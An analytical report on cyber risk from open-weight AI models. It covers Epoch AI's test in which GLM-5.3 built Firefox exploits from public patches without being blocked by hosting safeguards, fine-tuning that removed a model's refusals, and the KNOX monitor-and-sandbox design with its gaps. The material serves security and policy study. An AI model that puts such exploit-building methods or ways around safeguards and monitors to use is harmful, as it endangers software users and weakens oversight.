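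OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, gives vetted researchers access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* credits it with finding the PHP flaws and says that much of the recent high-profile research, including the discovery of critical flaws in the code-hosting software GitLab, came through the programme. The PHP flaws, at least, led to emergency fixes, but the public record consists mostly of individual discoveries like these, which don't show how many reported flaws are still unfixed.

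Open Source Shield, which Z.ai announced together with GLM-5.3, offers open-source developers free security audits, automated code checks and free use of the model, Inc. Russia reports. By mid-August, Z.ai's disclosure ledger (*披露账本*) listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 rated critical or high severity. Z.ai had made only 53 of the flaws public, and its totals don't include the number repaired. Maintainers may have quietly fixed some of the others. But two weeks later anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can probably find many of the flaws that remained unfixed.

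These figures don't measure the share of users who installed a fix. It is probably high for Firefox, because browsers update themselves, but it can be much lower for software that an administrator has to update by hand.

### Epoch AI's patch-gap experiment

Publishing a fix also creates a risk, because attackers can learn from it where the flaw was. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could build an attack on Firefox within that time, and *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises the results.

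Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public source code before it ships them to users. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements to make the flaws harder to spot. For each version of Firefox, Epoch gave GLM-5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and whatever information was public on the day of release. Epoch told the model to look for fixes that the version didn't yet contain, then let it work unaided for up to 48 hours. To succeed, the model had to build a web page that copied a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

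GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026 (156.0, 156.0.1, 157.0, 157.0.1, 158.0 and 158.0.1). The fastest successful attack took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. The first attacker would also have to pay some of these costs, but could then reuse the work. At $1,000 a version, keeping up with weekly releases for a year would cost about $52,000, which a criminal group could easily afford.

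The same method failed against Chrome, although Epoch spent around $100,000 on it. Epoch doesn't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

On the most recent Firefox versions, the public fixes didn't give the model enough to build an attack. It also needed a flaw that nobody had published, which it found again in every attempt. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Attacks on later versions should therefore be harder, and the $1,000 cost may already be out of date.

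Epoch presented the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like a real attacker, and no hosting provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, blocked it. A real attacker would still have to get people to visit the malicious page and avoid detection, neither of which Epoch tested.

Closed models could do similar work several months earlier. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, published the same week, put the cost at roughly $2,000 per exploit. Anthropic's and Epoch's tests aren't directly comparable, because Epoch let its model choose among all the available fixes. But by October, attackers no longer needed a restricted model for this kind of work.

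### How many days a user is exposed

The length of a user's exposure depends on three times:

exposure = days until the fix ships + days until the user installs it − days needed to build the attack

If the result is negative, the user has the fix before the attack is ready, and the exposure is zero.

Firefox and Chrome both update weekly. A fix that becomes public just after one release ships in the next, seven days later. If the attack takes two days to build and the user installs the update at once, the user is exposed for five days. If fixes become public at random times during the week, the average exposure falls to about 1.8 days per fix, because some fixes ship before the attack is ready.

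However, new fixes appear constantly, and an attacker needs only one that is useful. Epoch used fixes already public on release day and succeeded against six versions in a row. A Firefox user in that period could thus have been exposed about five days in every seven.

The table compares three release policies, again assuming that the fix becomes public at the worst moment.

| Release policy | Two-day attack, user installs at once | 12-hour attack, user installs at once | 12-hour attack, user installs two days late |
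|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly updates | 5 days | 6.5 days | 8.5 days |
| Daily updates | 0 | 0.5 days | 2.5 days |
| Fix kept private until it ships | 0 | 0 | 1.5 days |

Daily updates would help a lot, but only if each one included every fix already in the public code. If a fix spent two weeks in testing and attackers needed two days to turn it into an attack, users would be exposed for 12 days, however often the browser updated. Skipping the tests would also be risky, because many fixes turn out to be broken.

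Keeping fixes private works even better in theory, but it is awkward for open-source projects because their contributors review one another's changes in public. KIberblick mentions that somebody took less than ten minutes to scan a security fix proposed by a maintainer of the programming language OCaml.

Secrecy also ends when the update ships, because an attacker can compare the old program with the new one. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and it turned 8 of them into full attacks. Epoch hasn't tested open models on this task but expects the threat to grow. So a company that ships private fixes still needs its users to install them quickly.

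Epoch also advises developers not to publish fixes for several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. This takes little effort, although somebody first has to notice that the flaws can be combined.

### Software that updates slowly or not at all

Browsers are easier to protect than routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months and which especially worry the Epoch researchers. If a router's owner gets a fix 60 days after it becomes public, and an attacker needs two days to build an attack, the router is exposed for 58 days. Building the attack in 12 hours would only increase that to 59.5 days.

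Industrial equipment can take even longer to patch, because operators may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install an update and then check that the updated software still controls the machinery correctly. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* that many critical infrastructure providers find patching very difficult. She also questions how much organisations with few resources will gain from programmes like Glasswing.

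For these systems, operators have to make flaws harder to reach or exploit. They can disconnect equipment from the internet, or put a filter in front of it that blocks known attacks. The network company Cloudflare put such a filter in front of its customers' websites about nine hours before the disclosure of the PHP flaws. Operators can also use runtime protection, which changes a program so that certain flaws are harder to exploit, even before a patch exists. The technology chief of RunSafe Security recommends it in TechRadar's *Patch window is officially dead as AI finds bugs faster than humans*, pointing to memory flaws in energy, defence and transport software. RunSafe has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice makes sense for equipment that can't wait for a patch. Attackers may still find a way around these measures, so operators should treat them as temporary.

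Abandoned software is even harder to repair, because nobody may be responsible for writing the fix. About 73% of PHP installations ran versions without active support when the October flaws became public, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The organisation behind PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. It issued no official release for version 8.1 or older. It did publish minimal fixes for three of those versions, and some Linux distributions packaged fixes themselves, according to GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

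Some companies now offer to do this work. TechTarget reports that Red Hat and IBM have announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and deliver tested patches, while the security company Chainguard has committed $50 million and 100 engineers. Chainguard wants to maintain projects that have no other maintainer. This spending is well aimed because the shortage is in repairing flaws rather than finding them, but it won't protect servers whose owners never install the patches.

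### What happened in "Black October"

In October 2026, a run of serious disclosures and breaches that people online began to call "Black October" tested the whole process. The label covers very different events, and Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) points out that a newly disclosed flaw doesn't necessarily mean an attack has happened. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* followed up on five incidents that became public between 16 and 23 October.

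| Incident | Fixed or contained | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell | 21 October | Widespread attempts, with 24 firewalls compromised |
| Flaw in Brotli, a compression library | 21 October | Listed as exploited by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with few details |
| Four flaws in Plex, a home media server | Early August | Confirmed, including hidden cryptocurrency mining |
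| Flaw in GitLab | 21 October | None reported, though attackers tried an earlier GitLab flaw |
| Weak keys at eMudhra, which issued website certificates | 17 October | None confirmed |

PHP2Shell was the most alarming of these. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that details of the exploit leaked well before the patch was ready. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the official disclosure. Cloudflare's chief executive spoke of millions of attempts soon afterwards, and the UK took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution.

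Successful attacks were much rarer than attempts. An attacker has to adapt the exploit to each target, which takes considerable skill. The 24 compromised firewalls were in four countries, and two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

PHP2Shell also provided some of the best data on how quickly people install urgent fixes. According to Wiz, the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67% in the first week. Nearly half of the affected organisations were still vulnerable, however. Many products contain a copy of PHP that their owners don't know about. By 28 October, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products, of which it listed 144 as fixed, 218 as vulnerable and 354 as under investigation. The Plex attackers hit servers whose owners had ignored an update for more than two months, so they didn't need a leak.

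Calif and Wiz used closed AI models to help find the PHP flaws. Calif used OpenAI's models, and Wiz used its own. The firm that discovered the firewall campaign found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's server but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Hacktron reports no link between any of the five incidents and an open-weight model.

Hacktron also tested whether open models could have done the work. It gave five models the same working PHP exploit and asked them to adapt it to a new target, an isolated copy of the software behind Wikipedia. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in a little over six. GLM-5.3 made partial progress but hadn't broken into the target after more than 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash didn't complete the first step.

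This result comes from one exploit against one target, and OpenAI is a partner of Hacktron. But it fits Hacktron's earlier test, in which Pedhapati and colleagues found that open models were only slightly behind closed ones at finding flaws in a small web application. Open models seem to be further behind at turning a difficult flaw into a reliable attack.

The public evidence therefore doesn't support blaming open models for Black October. It can't rule out that they played some part, because an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no account records with a provider.

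### Would an open Mythos have been "more or less fine"?

A few weeks before these events, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in his newsletter Interconnects, argued that critics had exaggerated the danger. If Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents as existing trends accelerated, but no sudden jump in risk. His main evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos.

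Lambert was answering several warnings from April, which he later collected in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", with attackers finding unknown flaws in essentially all software. Lambert finds this last warning more reasonable than the others.

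After Black October, Lambert partly revised his view. On 30 October he wrote that he largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it and unsure whether "fine" was the right word. He now expects an expensive and difficult change in how the software industry works. He still doubts that public infrastructure will collapse, but he gives more credit to people who had warned of a new era of instability.

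Good evidence supports Lambert's side. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI help in the first half of 2026, about the same rate as for other flaws. Even after breaking into a system, attackers can find it hard to make money from stolen source code or customer data.

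His comparison with GLM-5.3 is weaker, because that model came out after nearly five months of repairs. If Mythos had been released openly in April, Firefox would not yet have had the 271 fixes in version 150, and maintainers would have had no warning. The comparison is still useful, because maintainers had fixed so few of the open-source flaws by the time GLM-5.3 appeared. If thousands of unrepaired flaws didn't lead to disaster in September, the repairs can't be the only reason for the calm. But Mozilla's repairs protected some 200 million people, while many of the unrepaired flaws may be in software that few attackers care about.

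A month was also too short a wait. In the first half of 2026, the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation was 80 days, counting only flaws that attackers exploited. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about two months when Lambert wrote his revision, so most of the damage they might cause could still be to come.

One of his earlier arguments is weaker now. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he estimated that running a model like Mythos might cost about $10,000 a day, which would limit the number of attackers. But Epoch rented access to GLM-5.3 and paid about $1,000 per successful attack. Attackers don't need to run the model themselves if hosting providers will do it cheaply and don't notice the misuse.

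Lambert is probably right that an open-weight Mythos wouldn't have brought down public infrastructure in April. His claim that it would have been "fine" is harder to defend, because attackers would have had the model while almost every flaw it could find was still unpatched. They could also have exploited the Firefox patch gap months earlier.

### How much repair is enough

Maintainers can't repair every flaw, and the number of fixes is a poor target. Suppose a system has 20 serious flaws and an attacker's model has a 30% chance of finding each one, so it will almost certainly find at least one. If the defenders repair 18 of them at random, the attacker still has a 51% chance. Now suppose some flaws are harder to find than others, and the defenders repair the 18 that models find most easily. If the attacker's model has only a 5% chance of finding each of the remaining two, its chance of finding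 at least one falls to about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why defenders gain most by searching with the same kind of model that attackers will have.

They also have to choose which systems to fix first. Tuskira suggests asking four questions about each flaw: whether the faulty code runs, who can reach it, whether there are signs of an attack, and whether existing controls already block such attacks. A moderate flaw in a router that anyone on the internet can reach may be more urgent than a critical flaw in a program used only in a laboratory.

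This suggests a reasonable standard for publishing a strong cyber model. The developer would first use the model, in a good harness, to look for flaws in the software that most people depend on and attackers can reach, such as browsers, operating systems, web servers and routers. It would publish the weights once maintainers had shipped fixes for the serious flaws the model could exploit and measurements showed that most exposed systems had installed the fixes. Operators of equipment that can't be updated would need enough warning to isolate it.

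The wait would need a time limit, because some owners never update and another developer may publish a similar model anyway. Firefox could probably meet the standard within weeks of a fix, since Mozilla has the staff to repair flaws and can reach its users. PHP would have failed it at the end of October, because nearly half of the affected organisations were still vulnerable a week after the disclosure.

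## Who could enforce isolation once the weights are public

Unlike software repair, isolation depends on the deployer, who can run the model without a sandbox. Others could require isolation through the licence, the site that distributes the weights, the company that hosts the model, or the chip that runs it. For the largest open models, the hosting company has the most influence, but only while those models need a data centre.

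### A licence condition

A developer could require in its licence that agents use the model only inside a sandbox with egress control. Adding this condition would cost almost nothing, and the developer could sue anyone who broke it.

So far, developers have used licences mainly to protect their revenue and their name. Moonshot AI's K2 licence of July 2025 was the standard MIT licence plus a requirement that very large commercial users display the model's name. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that the K3 licence goes further. Like the later K3.1 Pro licence, it requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if their annual revenue exceeds $20 million. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it.

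Moonshot could use these agreements to require isolation and customer checks, but the public licence contains neither condition. It also exempts internal use, meaning any use that doesn't make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to others. A company that only rents out machines probably doesn't need an agreement either, since the licence defines the restricted business as selling inference or fine-tuning.

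Moonshot would also have to find out what happens on other people's computers, which the licence gives it no right to inspect. A sandbox clause would mainly influence companies with a reputation and assets to lose, and many of these have good reasons to use a sandbox anyway.

### The download site

Hugging Face already lets developers withhold a model's files until a user asks for access. It could use the same mechanism to ask for proof of identity and a description of the sandbox in which the user will run the model. Checking an identity takes little work, but checking a sandbox would require skilled staff or remote access to the user's system. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on the site, so Hugging Face could check sandboxes only for the few most capable ones.

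Anyone who passes the check can upload a copy elsewhere. vLLM is a free program for running models, and its guide *Kimi K3* links to a version of K3 converted for Huawei's Ascend chips on another download site, ModelScope. Hugging Face could compare hashes to find identical copies on its own site, but this would miss converted or compressed ones.

The site has more influence over careless users, because many of them will copy the first command that works. Its page for K3 includes a command that allows the repository's code to run. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed copies of models, provides instructions for a compressed copy of an earlier model, Kimi K2.6. These instructions connect the model to a local agent program called OpenClaw with an option named "accept-risk". The site could instead offer a command that starts the agent in a sandbox. This would take some engineering work, and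 a determined user could avoid the sandbox by typing a different command.

Hugging Face may not want to be a gatekeeper. According to IDC (2026), it joined NVIDIA, Microsoft and others in a letter to policymakers after reports of possible US restrictions on open models.

### The hardware Kimi K3 needs

K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. The model uses only 16 of its 896 "experts" (blocks of weights) for each token, but the next token may need different ones, so the server has to keep all of them in memory. vLLM recommends at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. With eight, each chip would have to hold 195 GB of weights.

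Serving many customers takes more chips. NVIDIA publishes set-ups with 16 GB200 or GB300 chips, or 32 of the older H200. A Mozilla report lists 64 or more chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla describes K3 as open but says most people who have a copy can't run it.

Most people couldn't afford this hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of an H100, a common data-centre chip, at about $25,000, so 32 of them would cost about $800,000, not including the servers.

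Renting is much cheaper. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes running K3 on 32 H100s the day after the weights came out. The machines cost $64 an hour as spare capacity, which Hyperstack can reclaim at any time. At that price, a customer could rent them continuously for about 17 months before spending $800,000. Downloading the weights took about 32 minutes, and the model was ready 11 minutes after the software started. Hyperstack rents out these chips, so it had a commercial interest in making this look easy, but it published the logs.

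Software was no obstacle either, because vLLM supported K3 on release day, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). So a small company or a criminal group can afford to use K3 for a few days, but almost certainly in somebody else's data centre.

### What a hosting provider could require

When the weights came out, seven providers already offered K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. These providers can monitor their customers and block them at any time.

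However, these providers can't see where the customer's harness executes the model's commands. If they required a sandbox, they would have to trust the customer to use one, unless they ran the commands themselves. A provider could do that by selling a complete agent service, in which the customer uploads a project, the agent works on it in the provider's sandbox, and the customer gets the changed files back.

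The extra cost of a sandbox would probably be modest. In Hyperstack's test, the server had room for about 140,000 tokens of text in progress. If each agent needs 30,000, the server can run four at once, at $16 an hour each. A sandbox at an assumed price of 50 cents an hour would add about 3%. With newer chips, the model would cost less per agent, so the sandbox would be a larger share of the bill.

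A company that rents out bare machines doesn't normally see the prompts, but it knows who is paying and it controls the surrounding network. It can block a rented machine's outgoing connections on that network, where neither the agent nor the customer can remove the block. This would contain many accidents but do little against deliberate misuse, because the customer could copy the model's output and run the commands on another computer.

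Customer checks work better against misuse. Few customers need 32 linked H100s, so a provider could have a person review each such order. A review that took two hours of staff time at $100 an hour would add 13% to the price of a one-day rental but less than 0.5% to the price of a one-month rental.

The larger cost is lost business. If one provider demands identity documents, customers can go to another that doesn't, possibly in another country. Criminals can also get past the checks with a front company or a stolen identity. Restricting one brand of chip wouldn't stop people from avoiding the checks, since K3 also runs on AMD and Huawei chips. The checks would have to apply to all large providers, and somebody would have to test whether they worked. Hosting providers' safeguards didn't block any of Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox.

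### Models that fit on a desk

Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small is much harder to control this way. Tom's Hardware reports that a compressed version fits on a single B300 chip and needs at least 180 GB of memory. Renting one chip is too ordinary to justify a review, and a small firm could buy the chip and avoid hosting providers. This matters less here because the developer's tests found that the model gave no new help with dangerous tasks. But GLM-5.3-Flash's $20 exploit showed that small models can still be harmful.

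People have also been shrinking K3 itself. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* describes several compressed copies. Another method, pruning, removes whole experts. The community-made *Kimi K3 REAP640 IQ1 S GGUF* leaves out 256 of the 896 experts because they are rarely used for English text and code.

| Version of K3 | Size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,560 GB | At least 8 GB300 chips, or 32 H100s |
| Compressed by Unsloth, larger copy | 861 GB | 880 GB of memory |
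| Compressed by Unsloth, smallest copy | 594 GB | NVIDIA DGX Station, or a Mac Studio linked to a second device |
| Compressed and pruned | 441 GB | One Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory |

These copies are worse than the original. Unsloth's smallest one predicts the same most likely next token as the original about 79% of the time, and the 861 GB copy about 90%. Many of the differences will be harmless, such as one synonym for another, but some will be mistakes in code. The pruned copy loses much of K3's ability in Chinese and Japanese. Its maker reports that it still solved real programming tasks, which is worrying because coding and exploit-writing overlap so much. Neither Unsloth's figures nor the programming tasks measure how well these copies can attack software.

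Small hardware is also slow. vLLM ran the original model at 118 tokens a second for one user on 16 GB300 chips, and at 370 with a method that drafts several tokens ahead. Unsloth expects about 20 tokens a second even on data-centre chips. A job that spends all its time generating text and takes 12 hours at 120 tokens a second would take three days at 20, which would inconvenience an attacker but not seriously hinder them.

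### How long size remains a barrier

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Leading open models are about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. If both figures are right, a model that fits on a gaming chip would match a new open flagship two to eight months after the flagship's release. But Epoch cautions that the real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

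Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, expects slower change, with a model as capable as GLM-5.2 running on one gaming chip in roughly 18 months. Mozilla's figures also suggest that the smallest models still lag behind the top model. On a general index of ability, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, about 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 40, about 23 points below.

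Flagships are growing too. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* lists that model at 610 GB, and K3 is more than two and a half times as large. The newest abilities may therefore keep needing a data centre while those from a year earlier start to run on ordinary hardware. For planning, a reasonable guess is that a flagship's size protects against poorly funded attackers for a year. It offers almost no protection against a state, which can buy its own servers.

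### Releasing a key only to approved software

The chip could enforce isolation even on a machine that the deployer owns. This requires a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the rest of the computer can't read or change. A developer could use one as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, publishes the encrypted file and keeps the key.
2. The deployer downloads the file and starts the developer's approved software, including a harness and sandbox, inside the protected area.
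3. The chip calculates a hash of that software and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The signed result is the attestation.
4. The developer's key server verifies the signature and compares the hash with those of the approved programs.
5. If they match, the server sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
6. The software decrypts the weights there and runs the model. A graphics chip with similar protection does most of the calculations.

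If the deployer removes the sandbox from the software, the hash changes and the key never arrives. The approved software must also execute the agent's commands itself, because if it only returned text, the deployer could connect it to a harness with no sandbox. Even this arrangement doesn't stop a user from asking for an exploit and copying the finished code out.

### KNOX, a working design

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) builds a sandbox inside protected hardware so that regulators can test a model before its release without seeing the weights. It demonstrates attestation and protected execution, but a developer who wanted to distribute models this way would have to add the encrypted download and the key server.

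In KNOX, one model plans the exact sequence of actions from the user's request. Software then turns the plan into a list of permitted tools, system calls and stopping conditions. A second model carries out the work, and a monitor checks each action against the plan before allowing it. Linux kernel restrictions, including the Landlock and seccomp controls that OpenShell uses, catch forbidden system calls hidden inside a permitted tool. KNOX records every action and refusal in a chain of hashes, which the hardware signs so that a regulator can detect later changes.

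The researchers tested KNOX with an Intel processor, an NVIDIA H100 and simulated tools. The monitor blocked every action that departed from the plan. Of 100 forbidden system calls, the monitor alone prevented 74, and the monitor and kernel restrictions together prevented all 100. Rules that required judgement were less reliable. KNOX uses a language model to decide whether sharing someone's data would break privacy law, and for one of the three models tested, it allowed 18% of the unlawful disclosures.

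KNOX's checks added less than 1% to the running time. That excludes the slowdown from the protected hardware itself, which was under 7% in earlier benchmarks. At those rates, running K3 on Hyperstack's machines would cost about $5 an hour more. But the largest model that carried out tasks in the tests had 14 billion weights. K3 has 200 times as many, spread over chips that constantly exchange data, so its overhead could be much higher.

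The attestation also doesn't prove that the kernel applied the restrictions the software selected for the task, which matters for enforcing isolation. It proves only which software started and which restrictions that software selected. Duddu and colleagues describe a way to close this gap but leave it for future work.

KNOX's plan is also too rigid for many ordinary jobs. When the calendar agent's test failed because it couldn't download the holiday list, the agent could sensibly have used a stored copy. KNOX would block that step unless it was in the original plan. This is acceptable in a regulator's test, where the number of blocked actions is useful evidence, but it would be annoying in daily use.

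KNOX protects against hijacking and a compromised operating system on the server, but it assumes that the chip makers are trustworthy and that nobody attacks the machine physically. It also doesn't remove side channels, such as timing variations that can reveal secrets. Its most important limitation is that a deployer who wants to extract the weights from a machine in their own office has the physical access they need. Researchers have already taken secrets from protected hardware by attaching equipment to its memory.

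Trusted hardware would work better in a rented data centre, because the customer can't open the machine. The hosting provider would control the hardware and the developer would control the key, so a customer would have to defeat or deceive one of them. But the developer would have to approve every type of chip. Duddu and colleagues say their design could move to other processors with similar protection, but requiring such protection would exclude many machines that can run open models today. Hugging Face finds that Chinese developers increasingly use Huawei's chips alongside NVIDIA's, so a scheme that depended on one American manufacturer would miss part of the market.

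### What openness would lose, and what a leak would undo

A model distributed this way is in practice a closed model that customers run themselves, although anyone can download the file. Users can't examine the weights, compress them or move them to an unapproved chip. They can fine-tune the model only if the developer approves a program for it. They can still keep their prompts on their own premises, but they have no guarantee of permanent access, because the developer can stop issuing keys.

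The protection also ends once a readable copy leaks. The decrypted weights work just as well without a key server, and anyone who obtained them could publish them. The leak might come from a physical attack, a flaw in the approved software or an employee of the developer, which has to keep its own readable copy.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of places that run the model. If each had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten places and 87% with 200. The size of the file reduces the risk a little, because copying 1.56 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three and a half hours, and a hosting provider that monitors outgoing traffic might notice in time.

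Encryption can't protect K3, GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro, because their readable weights are already public. It would be most useful during a staged release, when a developer wants a hospital or a browser maker to test its own systems with a model that nobody else can download yet. With perhaps ten such partners, a leak would be fairly unlikely, and the protection would need to last only for the few months until publication.

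## What current law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53, two of the main AI laws already in force, requires anyone to run an open-weight model in a sandbox. They can require developers to test a model, describe its risks and report serious incidents, but they impose almost no obligations on people who download the weights.

The table puts the same four questions to each regime. "Binding" means that a public authority can penalise a breach.

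| Regime | Covers a developer who publishes weights? | What must it show first? | Isolation when the model runs? | Reaches the deployer or hosting provider? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Documentation or, for the riskiest models, tests and steps to reduce risk | No | Rarely | Binding, with fines since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Yes, if it signs | A report on why the risks are acceptable | Only at the developer, before publication | No | Voluntary |
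| California SB 53 | Yes, above a computing threshold | A public report on the model | No | No | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, if large | A published safety framework | No | No | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Only its six signatories | Nothing specific to weights | None reported | No | Voluntary |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI law | Nothing | No | No | No bill in the government's September 2026 update |
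| China's draft export controls | Yes, for the largest or leading models | Registration now, a licence later | No | Partly, for deployment abroad | Still a draft on 17 November 2026, but registration already applies |

California's SB 813 and Illinois' SB 315 are missing from the table because their final wording and their status in December 2026 are unconfirmed.

### The EU exemption for open models

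The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to write technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Open models are partly exempt. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the developer can skip both kinds of documentation if it publishes the weights, architecture and usage information, and the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. The copyright policy and training summary are still compulsory. GLM-5.3's MIT licence should qualify, but Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't, because it requires large resellers to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

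The exemption doesn't apply to a model with systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, lawmakers reasoned that an open licence and transparency are not enough to exempt a model that could do damage on this scale.

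ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is twice the EU's threshold, so at least the largest Chinese models should count as systemic-risk models.

Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four further duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. It must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, as Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* sets out. This last duty comes closest to hardening, but it covers the developer's own infrastructure, not the machines of, for example, a hospital that downloads the weights and runs the model itself.

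The hospital doesn't normally take on these duties. It could become a provider itself by modifying the model, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computing used for the original training. Anthropic used only a tiny fraction of that amount to remove most of GLM-5.3's refusals.

Separate rules for high-risk AI systems will apply to some deployers, including operators that use AI as a safety component in critical infrastructure. These rules require human oversight and cybersecurity but don't prescribe a sandbox. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for most of them and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

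General law still applies in the meantime. Breaking into someone else's server is a crime whichever model the attacker used, and the EU's NIS2 directive already requires essential services to manage their cybersecurity risks. A regulator could reasonably argue that a power company with an unconfined agent on its network had failed to meet that requirement.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 55. The relevant part is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

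The Code is much more specific than the Act about what must happen before publication. A signatory must assess four risks, including large-scale cyberattacks, and may proceed only if it judges them acceptable. Its tests must match what a realistic attacker could get out of the model, and the Code lists fine-tuning as one technique. Z.ai would therefore have needed something like Anthropic's test of an altered copy before releasing GLM-5.3. Signatories must also look for qualified outside evaluators. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, whereas Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights 11 days after it first offered the model online.

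By the time the model goes on the market, its developer must have given the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. A developer that starts with a hosted service and later publishes the weights would probably have to update this report before publishing them. Its original case is likely to rest partly on filters and account bans, which don't work on downloaded copies.

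Samwald and colleagues give staged access, including keeping the weights private at first, as an example of a safety measure. They also ask for measures that can withstand fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer plans to distribute the model. Trained refusals alone would not meet that standard for any strong open-weight model.

The Code calls for measurable risk levels and a safety margin, but each developer chooses its own limits. The Code does not specify how many exploits are too many, so a company could follow every step in it and still publish a model that another signatory would keep closed.

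The European Commission's list of signatories to the Code as of 1 August 2026 includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI, but not Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, the four Chinese companies behind many of the strongest open models. These four have therefore not promised to follow the Code, but the Act still binds them when they offer a model in the EU.

### The exemption for weaker models

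The Code exempts a model from Commitment 6, on security, if the model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. This exemption applies only to Commitment 6.

Commitment 6 covers theft, leaks and unauthorised access. There is little point in making a company protect a model from theft when a better one can be downloaded for free. The company must still test the model, reduce the risks of misuse and report incidents, because other commitments require it.

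It is not entirely clear what "inferior" means for a model that is worse than GLM-5.3 at hacking but better at biology. The Code has no scoring rule for such a case, but under it signatories should read every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk. The safest reading is that a model counts as inferior only if it is worse in every dangerous respect.

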